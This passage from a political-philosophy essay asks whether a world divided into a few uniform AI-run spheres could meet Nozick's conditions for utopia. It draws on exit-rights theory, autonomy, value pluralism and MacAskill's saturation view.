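An AI sphere with hundreds of millions of people would be a nation or a group of nations, so by Nozick's standard it would have no right to impose one way of life. His argument also does not need uniform communities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it puzzling and wholly unnecessary to assume that people will seek out others like themselves, so that communities differ from one another but not within themselves.

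### The archipelago

Scott Alexander, an American blogger, proposed a more detailed scheme in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He was worried about a conflict within liberalism. People's free choices can harm others indirectly, as when tobacco advertising leads more people to smoke or free doughnuts at work lead a colleague to break a diet. But if the state may ban whatever causes indirect harm, the strongest group can use this as an excuse to suppress any way of life it dislikes. Separate communities would let people regulate their own surroundings without regulating everyone else's.

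In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives ban sexual deviancy, libertarians abolish business regulation, and dieters ban open boxes of doughnuts. A central government, UniGov, has a few duties. It keeps an army, which all the communities pay for, to stop any of them from invading another. It also prevents them from harming one another through pollution and from broadcasting into a community that wants to keep certain media out.

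UniGov's most important duty is towards children, who did not choose the community they grow up in. Every child must take a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to leave. Anyone who wants to leave gets a free ticket, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop them. Communities may turn newcomers away, but the capital has promised to admit everyone. People who leave a high-tax community after it has paid for their education may owe extra tax, so that they don't benefit from the education without helping to pay for it.

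Alexander himself raises two of the strongest objections. The real world has no vast unsettled frontier, and people seldom use the exit rights they already have. Americans can move to Canada or to a state with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few do so for political reasons, because friends, family, jobs and property keep them where they are. He therefore calls the archipelago a pure case to compare ourselves with, not a practical plan. In practice he recommends tolerance for groups that want to go their own way, and more subcultures inside existing societies, many of them online.

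The LessWrong user EverythingWrongWithSSC made several objections to the archipelago. Nobody explains who would staff or control UniGov's army, or who would write the lessons that every child must attend. The islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Any quarrel could lead people to found a new island, until most communities had one or two members. The need for goods that only a large economy can produce would also keep people in big communities that they disliked. Finally, the user argued that we can't draw conclusions about our world from a scenario that starts with a wizard.

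Commenters replied that no model transfers completely to the real world, and that this one helps people judge whether a change, such as the secession of Texas, would bring us closer to the archipelago. They are right about models, but Nozick's warning about near misses applies here too. A world with separate communities and no UniGov resembles the archipelago more than a single liberal state does, but it could easily be worse to live in. The commenters also didn't say who would control UniGov. Nozick leaves the same gap, saying that he has nothing special to add to what others have written about checks and balances.

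### Two or three spheres, condition by condition

If the only shortfall were a small number of communities, the framework's conditions could still be partly met. Nozick expects that many people will find no community that exactly matches their values and will settle for the closest. Suppose people care about ten yes-or-no questions, opinion on each is evenly split, and a person's answer to one doesn't predict their answers to the others. If the whole world lives by one set of answers, the average person agrees with five of them. If two uniform spheres give opposite answers to all ten, and people can move freely to the one that suits them better, the average rises to about 6.2, though only one person in 512 finds a perfect match. Real opinions come in clusters, so two spheres that matched the largest clusters would do better. The gain is modest and depends on free movement.

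The small number of spheres does more harm to people's bargaining power. The doctor in the example did well because rival villages could not collude. Two or three powers easily could, for instance by agreeing to send back one another's emigrants. Bargaining power also depends on a community having something to lose when people leave. Alexander expects oppressors to relent once their workers have left for the factory down the road. If AI systems did the work instead, the oppressors might barely notice the departures, and might be glad to see dissidents go. So the threat of leaving would restrain a sphere's rulers only while they needed its people, or at least cared how many they had.

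The difficulty of leaving is also a matter of degree. AI could make leaving easier, because good translation would help people work and make friends in another sphere. It could also make leaving harder, if a person's qualifications, savings and medical records were all held in systems that the other sphere did not recognise. Money can solve part of the problem, as UniGov's free tickets do. Until leaving is easy, we could not infer that people were content from the fact that few of them left.

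Neither scheme gives anyone a right to enter a particular community. Nozick describes communities that people can enter "if they are admitted". In the archipelago, a refusal does limited harm, because there are many other islands and the capital takes everyone. With only two spheres, one refusal leaves a person with nowhere else to go. Their right to leave is then useless, so the argument fails for them. One sphere could fix this by firmly promising to admit everyone, as the capital does. People might not like its way of life, but they would have somewhere to go.

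The right to found a new community is harder to supply. A group that settled somewhere new would need land, chips and models, and even Kazakhstan, with a government and two supercomputers, has to get the core technology from others. Open-weight models would help for as long as somebody kept publishing them. The argument fails without the right to found, because the filter receives no new candidates and people can only choose between the two or three societies that already exist. They also lose the protection Bob had because he could live alone without anyone else's permission.

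A power could restore the right by letting groups found communities on its own territory, run them by their own rules and instruct their AI systems as they chose. But if people differ as much as Nozick believes, a sphere that allowed this would soon stop being uniform. If nobody founded a community because everyone already agreed, uniformity would do no harm on his account. Where people disagree, a sphere can stay uniform only by denying them this right, which the framework requires. Alexander's practical advice also favors diversity within a sphere, since the subcultures he hopes for would grow up inside existing societies.

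Both schemes also need a referee stronger than any of the parties. Nozick's central authority would stop invasions, settle disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. Two or three AI powers would have nobody above them. Deterrence might still keep the peace between them, but it would not help a citizen whose own government refuses to let her leave, unless another power were willing to risk a conflict on her behalf. So the argument fails here too, at least until the powers bind themselves to rules that somebody else can enforce. A referee able to overrule them would itself need great power, which brings back the unanswered question of who controls UniGov.

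The remaining condition is that nobody designs people's wants to suit the place where they live. Every society shapes its children, so today's parents and schools already fail this condition to some extent, but they work separately and often clumsily. In a sphere where one power's systems taught every child and advised every adult, that power could know fairly well which upbringing produces contented citizens, and could provide it. Nozick forbids the creators of his imaginary worlds to do this. Open borders would then not save the argument, because people would not want to leave, and nobody could tell from their staying whether the society was good for them. UniGov's solution is to have a teacher from outside tell people about other societies, but in a uniform sphere that lesson would come from the same system that taught everything else.

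A single power could meet most of these conditions inside its own sphere more easily than two rival powers could meet them between theirs. It has land and computing to offer new communities, it can guarantee free movement between them, and its courts can act as referee. It could also let many different groups teach children. It would have to accept limits on its own power, which is a lot to ask, but an agreement between spheres would require every power to accept such limits at once.

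## What does uniformity cost people who cannot leave?

The devout woman from the earlier example, whom we can call Ruth, was born into a sphere centred on individual achievement. She knows that a religious sphere exists and that its way of life would suit her. But her government will not let her leave, the religious sphere will not admit her, or she cannot afford the move. Does the religious sphere's existence do her any good?

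The other sphere may do her some good. If books and news cross the border, she can learn how people there pray and bring up their children, and she can point to them when she argues for change at home. She may also feel less alone in her convictions. But she then knows what she is missing, and her neighbours may suspect her of sympathy with a rival power. Either way, she has to live the life her own sphere offers.

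In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz held that people live autonomously when they are part-authors of their own lives. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, lists three conditions: the capacity to run one's own life, an adequate number of significant options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and lives there with enough food. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important. As Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options*, nobody need have pushed or tricked him into the pit. He lacks autonomy because he has no worthwhile options.

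Ruth is much better off than the man in the pit, since her sphere may offer her a thousand careers. But Wall argues that options do nothing for a person's autonomy if none of them engages that person, however good they are. He also denies that imagined options are enough. For example, you might weigh several possibilities and get the one you chose, then learn that it was the only one you could have had. By this standard, a society that Ruth can read about but never enter is not one of her options. Wall also thinks the source of an obstacle matters less than people usually suppose, so a fare she cannot afford may reduce her autonomy almost as much as a border guard would.

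### One person's loss and another's gain

A defender of uniform spheres could answer that the world still contains the life Ruth wants, because somebody in the religious sphere is living it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), criticised utilitarianism for this kind of reasoning, which he thought ignored the distinction between persons. You may sensibly put up with the dentist now to avoid toothache later, because you are the one who benefits. But when Ruth loses and a stranger gains, nobody experiences both. Nozick made the same objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, arguing that there are only different people with their own lives, and no larger social being that makes a sacrifice for its own good.

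This argument, usually called the separateness of persons, does not prove that the stranger's gain counts for nothing. Every tax and law leaves somebody worse off. A utilitarian could also say, following the economist John Harsanyi, that without knowing where she would be born, Ruth would have accepted the arrangement if it offered her a better life on average.

Without movement between spheres, it might not even do that. In the earlier example, two spheres give opposite answers to ten questions on which opinion is evenly split, and free movement raises the average person's agreement with their sphere from five answers to 6.2. If people are born into the spheres at random and nobody can move, the average stays at five, the same as in a world with a single set of answers. If one in ten of those who would gain by moving can do so, the average is 5.1. About 4% of people then gain an average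 of 3.3 answers each, and everybody else gains nothing. The example probably exaggerates how many people are badly placed, because real people would agree more often with the sphere they grew up in.

### A right to leave and very little else

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that a free society can tolerate illiberal communities as long as their members are free to leave. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), which predates Alexander's archipelago and is separate from it, describes a society of many communities that no single authority controls. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes Kukathas as calling the right to leave inalienable and the individual's only fundamental right. A community may restrict speech or treat men and women unequally, but it may not force anyone to stay. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, adds that the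 state owes such communities no subsidies or help surviving, and that they wither if their members stop supporting them.

Kukathas rests this on freedom of conscience, which he separates from autonomy. Norton (2003) retells Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*. The fisherman knows little of the world beyond his village and can hardly evaluate his own beliefs, but he has friends, family, skills he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that the fisherman may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his outlook. So Kukathas would not accept Raz's view that a good life needs a range of options.

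Other liberals would condemn some regimes even if they were easy to leave. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) gives the example of a theocratic republic with an Inquisition and a torture chamber. The philosopher Michael Otsuka challenges this view because he thinks free and informed consent is enough to make authority legitimate. But he sets a much higher standard for consent than Kukathas does. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) explains that Otsuka would require even a theocracy to give its young people the knowledge to choose another society and the ability to do well there.

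### What leaving costs

In 1748, David Hume argued against the idea that staying in a country shows consent. He asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can really choose to leave. He thought we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

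Baccarini and Perhat make a similar argument with an invented woman called Meliha. She lives in a closed community where her husband makes every important decision, and she hates it. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she does not know that she could live differently elsewhere. If she found out, she would still face a journey that would probably kill her, and then a society in which she had none of the skills she needed. Kukathas answers such cases by saying that every choice means giving something up, and that an employer who raises your wages also makes it more expensive to quit. Baccarini and Perhat reply that all of Meliha's alternatives are miserable, and that her community's policies made them so.

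They also ask why Kukathas forbids communities to hold members by force. He lets a majority withhold education as a matter of conscience, to preserve the group, but a majority might want to use force for the same reason. If freedom to leave is important enough to rule out force, it seems important enough to rule out deliberately making people unable to leave.

But some costs of leaving are nobody's fault. Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) distinguishes three kinds of cost. Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself, and no state can remove them. For example, a woman who leaves the Catholic Church loses its sacraments. Associative costs come from other people using their own freedom. Her devout relatives may stop inviting her to dinner, and a liberal state should not forbid that. External costs are penalties that the group has no right to impose, such as getting her sacked from a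 job unconnected to the Church, and the state should prevent them or compensate for them.

The line between these is often disputed. *Rights of Exit* (Green 1998) cites a Canadian case in which two Hutterites sued their colony for a share of its communal property after it had expelled them. The Supreme Court upheld the colony's religious autonomy, and the two got nothing. If Ruth's sphere cancelled her pension and professional licence when she left, those would be external costs on Barry's scheme, but the government that ought to remove them would be the one that had imposed them.

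The harms also fall unequally. Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, argued that girls and women often lack the means to leave that their brothers have, so they are less free even with an equal right to exit. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, writes that a woman who leaves a minority community may lose her property, custody of her children and contact with her family, and that in some places no mainstream society is open to her. Norton thinks poor people have a real right to leave only if they have had an education and can find another way to support themselves. He accepts much of Kukathas's theory, but fears that without real exit it could produce a "mosaic of tyrannies".

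Some ties keep people from leaving even when they have the money and the legal right to go. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini wrote in Java in 1899. She believed that she could break the old traditions that confined her, but not the bond of love for her parents. Fagan describes people for whom leaving would also mean becoming a different person. He draws on Sawitri Saharso's research on abused Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. They have the same legal right to divorce as anyone else, but many grew up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage makes her a mature woman. A wife who leaves may also disgrace the family she would return to. Fagan argues that people with an equal right to leave may not be equally able to use it, though he accepts that many do leave and does not claim that culture wholly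 determines anyone.

Zucker thinks people should be able to leave a community in part, which she calls gradational exit. A woman could withdraw from one practice, such as an unwanted marriage arrangement, and keep the rest of her community, with support from legal aid and welfare. Many people who feel trapped would probably prefer this to emigration. It would help Ruth more than another sphere she cannot reach, but it requires room for neighbours to live differently, which a uniform sphere lacks.

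### Kukathas's reply, and why it fails to protect a sphere

Kukathas agrees with his critics that elites usually dominate their groups, that families bully daughters into marriages, and that people may accept a practice only because they grew up with it. He also admits that his theory leaves children at the mercy of their groups, even when the practices are as bad as genital mutilation. But he doubts that a more powerful state would help, because people who can capture power in a village are also well placed to capture it in the capital, and states tend to regulate in their own interests. His example is Australia, where well-meaning officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, a policy that ended only in the 1970s.

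He also argues that if a woman is powerless because her upbringing taught her to submit, outsiders do not empower her by declaring that her preferences are not really hers. He therefore treats acquiescence as a sign of minimal legitimacy, which should make outsiders cautious but does not put a practice beyond criticism. *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (Martínez Vera, 2013), a law thesis that discusses the 2012 chapter, reports a bolder claim, that the worse people's situation is, the greater their incentive to leave. Hardship does increase the incentive, but poverty and abuse can also take away the money and confidence people need to leave.

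These replies have some force when the alternative is a government that reforms every village by decree, but they do not help the case for a uniform AI sphere. Kukathas defends small communities because they keep power dispersed, and he warns against letting any one tradition dominate a diverse society. A power whose systems teach, advise and police hundreds of millions of people is the kind of authority he fears. Martínez Vera also reports that Kukathas wants people to have somewhere to go when they leave. He pictures each group within a wider society, whereas outside a sphere there may be only one rival, which might not admit people who leave.

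Green observes that churches and clubs restrict their members in ways that would be plainly unjust if a state did the same to its citizens, and that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". He asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that group members need no other rights. Whatever the answer for churches, hardly anyone thinks a right to emigrate would excuse a state for denying its citizens every other right. A sphere would be as hard to leave as a state, and probably harder, so the right to leave would excuse it even less.

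### When others leave

People who cannot leave are also affected when others do. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the main effects in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). The option to leave can strengthen voice, because those in charge listen more carefully to people who might go. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality and would have protested most effectively are often among the first to leave. For this reason, Hirschman noted, Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

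Suppose that 100 people in a sphere of 1,000 reject its way of life, and that the 30 best organised and best paid of them emigrate. Dissenters still make up about 7% of the sphere, down from 10%, but they have lost most of their leaders. The dissenters who remain are poorer or have elderly parents to care for, and the sphere is slightly more uniform than before. A border open only to the talented could therefore leave Ruth worse off than a closed one.

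Departures can also strengthen protest among those who stay. Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 to explain the fall of East Germany. For decades, departures to the West had taken people away from the opposition, but in 1989 a sudden exodus through Hungary exposed the government's weakness and brought people onto the streets, some of them chanting that they were staying. The effect seems to depend partly on whether departures shock those who remain or quietly remove their allies. Rulers who can choose which dissidents to release, and when, can usually remove them quietly.

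Large institutions are also hard to leave unless you can do without one or have another to join. The blogger srconstantin argues that empires give their people little voice but some room to follow their own customs, while leaving altogether means giving up the empire's technology, comforts and protection. An AI sphere would probably resemble such an empire, but a uniform one would not leave people room for their own customs.

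### The case for leaving other societies alone

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defended a strong presumption against outsiders using force to change a society, even when people are stuck in it and it suits them badly. He argued that foreigners should normally assume that a people and its government fit each other, because a community has a right to work out its own political life, even if it does so badly. He made exceptions for cases such as massacre and enslavement. The presumption binds only foreigners, so it gives a government no claim to its own citizens' loyalty, and they may rebel if they choose.

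David Luban objected in 1980 that this confuses a nation with the state that rules it. He wrote that a tyranny may fit its people only "the way the sole of a boot fits a human face". He thought individuals' rights to security and subsistence, not the standing of communities, should decide when intervention is just. In his reply the same year, Walzer imagined that Algeria had become a repressive religious state and that Sweden had a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if someone put it in their water. They would forget their old political and religious culture and feel no loss. Walzer thought Sweden should not use the chemical, because the Algerians would no longer be living by a politics of their own.

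Luban seems to be right about the standing of communities where a government rules by fear, since its survival is then weak evidence of what the community wants. Walzer's presumption also assumes that a people can free itself if enough of them want to, and automated policing could make that assumption false. But there is a reason for restraint besides respect for communities, which is that a war between two AI powers could kill far more people than it freed, and Ruth might be among the dead. Outsiders could still act without invading, by admitting refugees or sending in information.

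In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that liberal peoples should accept "decent" illiberal peoples as equals rather than just tolerate them, even if they favour one religion. A decent people is peaceful, secures basic human rights and consults all its groups, and its officials must take dissent seriously. Because it does not give every religion equal standing, Rawls required it to allow emigration and to help those who want to leave. A sphere that stayed uniform by silencing dissent would not meet his standard, even if it let people leave.

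Rawls considered the objection that a right to emigrate is pointless if nobody has to let you in. He answered that many rights are like this, such as the right to marry, which also depends on someone else agreeing. The comparison is fair in a world of many countries, but with only two spheres, Ruth's right to leave is like a right to marry when there is only one other person in the world.

### How many people move, and how many would like to

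Migration is rare. About 304 million people, or 3.7% of humanity, lived outside their country of birth in 2024, according to UN figures reported by Rudaw, a news outlet in Iraqi Kurdistan. In 2010 the figure was just over 220 million, or 3.1%. Many migrants had moved only to a neighbouring country, which would not help Ruth if both countries belonged to the same sphere.

Far more people would like to go. In 2025, Gallup asked more than 144,000 adults in 140 countries whether they would move permanently to another country if they could. About 15% said yes, or some 900 million people worldwide, according to NextShark's *Fewer migrants see America as their future amid tougher US immigration policies*. Of these, 15% would choose the United States and 9% Canada, and no other country gets more than about 5%. The people who name the United States number about 134 million, more than a third of its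 present population, so it probably wouldn't admit most of them even if every government let its citizens leave.

The figure of 900 million doesn't measure how many people are in Ruth's position, because people who wish to move may not plan to, and many of them want better wages rather than a society with different values. The other 85% may not all be content where they are, since some of them may have given up on moving because they think it's impossible.

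Few governments now stop nearly everyone from leaving, as North Korea does. Selective restrictions are much more common. The American organisation Freedom House, in *No Way In or Out* (2024), counted at least 55 governments that used travel bans, passport refusals and similar measures to control the movement of people they saw as threats. Some of these measures keep exiles out rather than critics in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. Most people who want to move today probably find it harder to enter another country than to leave their own.

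### People who never want to leave

Ruth at least knows what she wants. Suppose her daughter grows up with an AI tutor that knows her well and gently steers her away from religion, so at twenty she doesn't want to leave. Has she lost anything because of uniformity?

Kukathas would say that she is free. He gives the similar example of Fatima, a villager whose role is to be a wife and mother. She has never thought of living differently and may not even know that she could leave, but nobody would stop her, and she does not reject her life. Baccarini and Perhat respond with the example of Meghan, a judge who convicts a defendant in good faith after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. Meghan does what she thinks is right, but the agency has really decided the case. In the same way, they argue, people whose community controls what they can learn may be living by the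 conscience of the powerful instead of their own.

But every child's wants come from somewhere, and parents in a free society also choose what to teach and leave out a great deal. Intention does not cleanly separate the two cases either. Halley's *Culture Constrains* criticises Will Kymlicka, another theorist of multiculturalism, for ruling out deliberate restrictions on members' freedom but taking the unintended effects of preserving a culture less seriously. A tutor that steered children only because its makers wanted happy customers might narrow their wants as much as one following a ministry's orders.

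A better test is whether a person could have met other influences and acted on them. Ordinary upbringing usually passes to some extent, because teachers disagree, cousins gossip and teenagers rebel. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin relied on this when critics asked about women who do not complain of their subordinate position. She advised listening especially to younger women, because older women have built their lives around the rules and often owe their status to passing them on. In a sphere where one system taught everybody, the young might give the same answers as the old.

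Outsiders could then learn very little from people's contentment. Suppose that in an ordinary society 80% of people want to stay if life there is good, and 40% if it is bad. If a randomly chosen person says she wants to stay, her answer doubles the odds that life there is good. But if a sphere's schooling makes 95% of people want to stay whether life is good or bad, her answer does not change the odds. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Fagan quotes, makes the moral version of this point when she says that consent does not make an arrangement legitimate if people lacked the capacity or opportunity to do anything else.

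Whether the daughter has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well. If only happiness counts, she may have lost nothing and may even be happier than her mother. If autonomy is good for people whether or not they want it, as Wall assumes, she has lost something she will never miss. Philosophers have not settled this, but the second view explains why Walzer's chemical seems wrong even though nobody would regret it afterwards. It should seem just as wrong for a government to use such a chemical on its own people.

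The chemical also shows why outsiders could not simply reverse the process. Reshaping the daughter to want what Ruth wants would repeat the wrong. Baccarini and Perhat would give people information and the skills to live elsewhere, and would accept their decision if they chose to stay, as Fatima might. But such help has to reach children while their wants are still forming, because once everyone in a sphere has grown up content, hardly anyone there will ask for it.

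## Is variety between societies worth as much as variety within them?

Whether it matters that variety lies within societies or between them depends on why variety is good. Ruth gains little from a religious life that exists only where she cannot go. But a world might be better for containing many ways of life even if nobody in particular benefits.

### Goods that conflict

Isaiah Berlin, an Oxford historian of ideas, was the best-known defender of value pluralism, the idea that real goods conflict and no single scale ranks them. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he gives liberty and equality as an example of ultimate values that collide, since "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", and justice and mercy as another. Suppose a judge has to sentence a single mother who stole from her employer. It would be just to give her the same sentence as anyone else, but merciful to give her a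 lighter one, because otherwise her children will go into care. The judge may have good reasons for her decision, but either way she gives up something valuable, and what she gains does not replace it.

Berlin's opponents are monists, who think that every moral question has one correct answer and that all the answers fit together. Crowder (2006), in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, takes Jeremy Bentham as the classic case because he used utility as a common currency for all other values. Crowder (2017) explains in *The Philosophy of History* that pluralists think no such currency exists, because the value of one basic good cannot be translated into the terms of another. No ranking of goods is therefore right in every case, though one can be right in a particular case. A trial judge should put justice before loyalty, while a parent at her child's football match should put loyalty first.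 Pluralists are not relativists, since they think that these goods are real and that some of them matter everywhere. Crowder admits that nobody can prove pluralism, because somebody might yet find a formula that reconciles everything. But more than two thousand years of Western philosophy have not produced one, and people still regret giving up a good even when they are sure they chose well.

Berlin thought values could clash between cultures, between groups in one culture, between two people and within one person. So pluralism alone does not settle where variety should lie. Three philosophers who accept pluralism, John Gray, William Galston and George Crowder, disagree about what follows from it.

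### Gray, Galston and Crowder

Gray's *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) argues that basic goods conflict and have no single correct ranking, and that different regimes, including some illiberal ones, each achieve a worthwhile mix of goods that the others cannot. He concludes that regimes should aim for peaceful coexistence, which he calls *modus vivendi*, instead of trying to make every society liberal. Weinstock notes in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* that this position is radical because it treats liberalism itself as the expression of one particular set of values.

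A defender of uniform spheres could adopt this argument and say that the devout sphere and the achievement sphere each realise goods that the other must do without. Its weakest point is the premise that each regime's mix of goods is worth having. Pluralism rules out a complete ranking of societies, but one society can still be worse than another in every respect that matters. Gray also assumes that the regime chooses between goods. But if no ranking of goods is correct, two people in the same society can reasonably rank them differently, and their government has no better grounds than a foreign power for imposing its own ranking on them. Peace is only one good among many, so a pluralist cannot hold that it always comes first. Crowder objects that, on Gray's view, liberals could defend human rights only where people already accept them, which is where rights least need defending. That would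 be unwelcome to liberals, but it does not show that Gray is wrong.

Galston is more interested in variety among groups inside one state. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he starts from the premise that goods cannot be fully ranked, so nobody can show that one way of life is best for everyone. He adds that people have a strong interest in living by their own understanding of what gives life value. He concludes that the state should normally leave groups alone, even illiberal ones, as long as their members can leave. He counts members as able to leave only if they know about the alternatives, can assess them, are free from brainwashing and are fit for life elsewhere.

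The philosopher Richard Arneson argues in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* that the impossibility of ranking values is no reason for toleration. Liberty is itself one of the conflicting goods, so pluralism gives it no automatic priority over whatever a government could achieve by restricting it. Galston's argument therefore has to rest mostly on his premise about living by one's own understanding, which would support toleration even if pluralism were false. Green also points out in *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of the book, that Galston explains value pluralism without defending it. Galston's groups, like Nozick's communities, need a state above them to protect people who leave, and AI spheres would have no such state.

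Crowder thinks that pluralism supports variety inside each society. He argues that every basic good matters in itself, so we should downgrade one only for a good reason. He also holds that liberal rights let people pursue a wider range of goods than any other political framework does, and concludes that pluralists should be liberals. Personal autonomy has a special place in his liberalism because he thinks people who face conflicting goods need to think for themselves. They cannot simply follow a tradition, since each tradition is only one disputable ranking of goods. He disagrees with Galston here, and thinks that values should vary within cultural groups as well as among them.

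This argument doesn't show that taking every good seriously means wanting each society to make room for as many as possible. A pluralist could count the goods across the whole world and be satisfied if different societies specialised. Some goods also depend on a whole community taking part. When everybody in a town keeps the Sabbath, the streets have a quiet that one devout family cannot create in a city that trades all week. A society that protects every individual's choice to open a shop on the Sabbath may lose that quiet.

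This seems to be the best pluralist argument for differences between societies, but it supports small societies much better than AI spheres. A town is large enough for a shared Sabbath, and few goods seem to need hundreds of millions of people to live alike. One sphere could contain many such towns, along with cities where people each live in their own way, while two uniform spheres would have room for only two shared ways of life. Uniform spheres would also lose the goods that depend on neighbours being different, such as arguing with a friend about religion or being able to change your mind without emigrating.

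### The problem of a monoculture

Berlin gives no way to measure how much a world gains from one more way of life. The philosopher William MacAskill has tried to provide such a measure in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He developed the saturation view with Christian Tarsney. It belongs to population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

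It addresses a puzzle about two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ greatly from one another. In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. Variety seems better to MacAskill, and probably to many readers, but two plausible principles together imply that Homogeneity is better. Under Pareto, an outcome improves if somebody becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. Under Anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

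Suppose we raise everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person, while leaving their lives as different as before. This is an improvement by Pareto. The improved world has the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety.

MacAskill's monoculture problem is that, under most theories of population ethics, the best use of fixed resources is to find the life that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it as often as possible. This has had little practical importance so far, because nobody can copy a person, and governments that enforced uniformity tended to make people worse off. But if digital minds become possible, a future civilisation could copy them exactly and in enormous numbers.

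The saturation view solves the problem by rejecting both principles in cases where variety changes. It places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place and the area around it, and better experiences give more light. Every place has a maximum brightness that it can approach but never reach. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map, minus a similar total for bad experiences. In the draft's simplified version, a region that receives *x* units of wellbeing has a value of *x*/(*x* + 1). Three units are worth 0.75 and nine are worth 0.9, so the first three add five times as much as the next six.

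The discount applies to near-copies as well as exact ones, so changing the colour of a background object would not make an old experience count as new. But copies still have value. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill writes that a second blissful copy adds almost as much as the first.

The limit on brightness also helps with what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If the value of a world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of wonderful ones. MacAskill avoids this by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the map, however many there are. He defends the assumption partly by arguing that it gives the right answer.

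### Two uniform spheres or one varied one

To see what the view implies for spheres, suppose the world always has 12 units of wellbeing, each way of life occupies one region of the map, and no region lights up another.

| Arrangement | Wellbeing in each way of life | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|
| One sphere with six ways of life | 2 | 6 × 2/3 = 4 |
| Two spheres with three ways of life each, all different | 2 | 6 × 2/3 = 4 |
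| Six uniform spheres, all different | 2 | 6 × 2/3 = 4 |
| Two uniform spheres with different ways of life | 6 | 2 × 6/7 ≈ 1.7 |
| Two uniform spheres with the same way of life | 12 | 12/13 ≈ 0.9 |

The varied sphere is worth more than twice as much as the two uniform ones. It would still equal them with only 2.4 units of wellbeing, a fifth as much. The uniform spheres could never reach 4 by becoming happier or more populous, because neither way of life can contribute more than 1.

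On this view, though, a difference between spheres is worth exactly as much as the same difference within one. Six ways of life are worth 4 whether they share one sphere, divide into two or have a sphere each. Two uniform spheres score badly only because they contain just two ways of life. Whether anyone can move between spheres doesn't affect the total either, so an arrangement could score 4 and still leave Ruth in the wrong place.

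Real spheres would probably lose far less than the table suggests. MacAskill prefers a version of the view in which the discount hardly applies until the number of near-copies is astronomical (his illustration is trillions of trillions of trillions). If a region in the example needed 1,000 units to reach half its maximum brightness instead of one, the varied sphere would be only 0.4% better than the two uniform ones. With a few billion people, his view would be nearly the same as adding up wellbeing.

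The map also sorts experiences, not value systems. People who all shared one religion would still fall in love, lose their parents and learn the violin, so a uniform sphere need not resemble Homogeneity. The map's layout is also open to dispute. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* contrasts the view with a very different one, in which experience is not something to lay out on a fixed map and score. MacAskill allows that moral judgement may settle which kinds of experience count as similar. Someone who thinks devotion and ambition are deeply different will place them far apart, and will conclude that a second sphere adds a lot. The view cannot settle how much a second sphere adds independently of such judgements.

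MacAskill suggests one reason for groups to stay different deliberately. If many future beings each tried to live as well as possible, they might all settle on the same best life, even though they would all prefer a more varied world. Variety would then be a public good, and they could agree that different groups would live differently. Spheres might make such an agreement, but some people would have to accept a less good life, and somebody would have to decide who. If Berlin is right, there may be no single best life to settle on.

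### Who benefits from the variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the most direct objection in the comments on Forethought's newsletter. He argued that turning Homogeneity into Variety requires making some people's lives worse without making anyone's better, because no one gains from the universe being more varied.

MacAskill replies that his claim concerns the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also reject Pareto. He also argues that most people offered an extremely long life would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. If variety is good within a life, he thinks, it may be good across lives too, since morally speaking we may all be living one life. Many people will not accept the step from one life to many, since nobody lives in both spheres. Another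 reader of the newsletter objected to the saturation view by appealing to the separateness of persons, Rawls's objection to utilitarianism. On the saturation view, your happiness matters less because strangers have already had happiness like yours.

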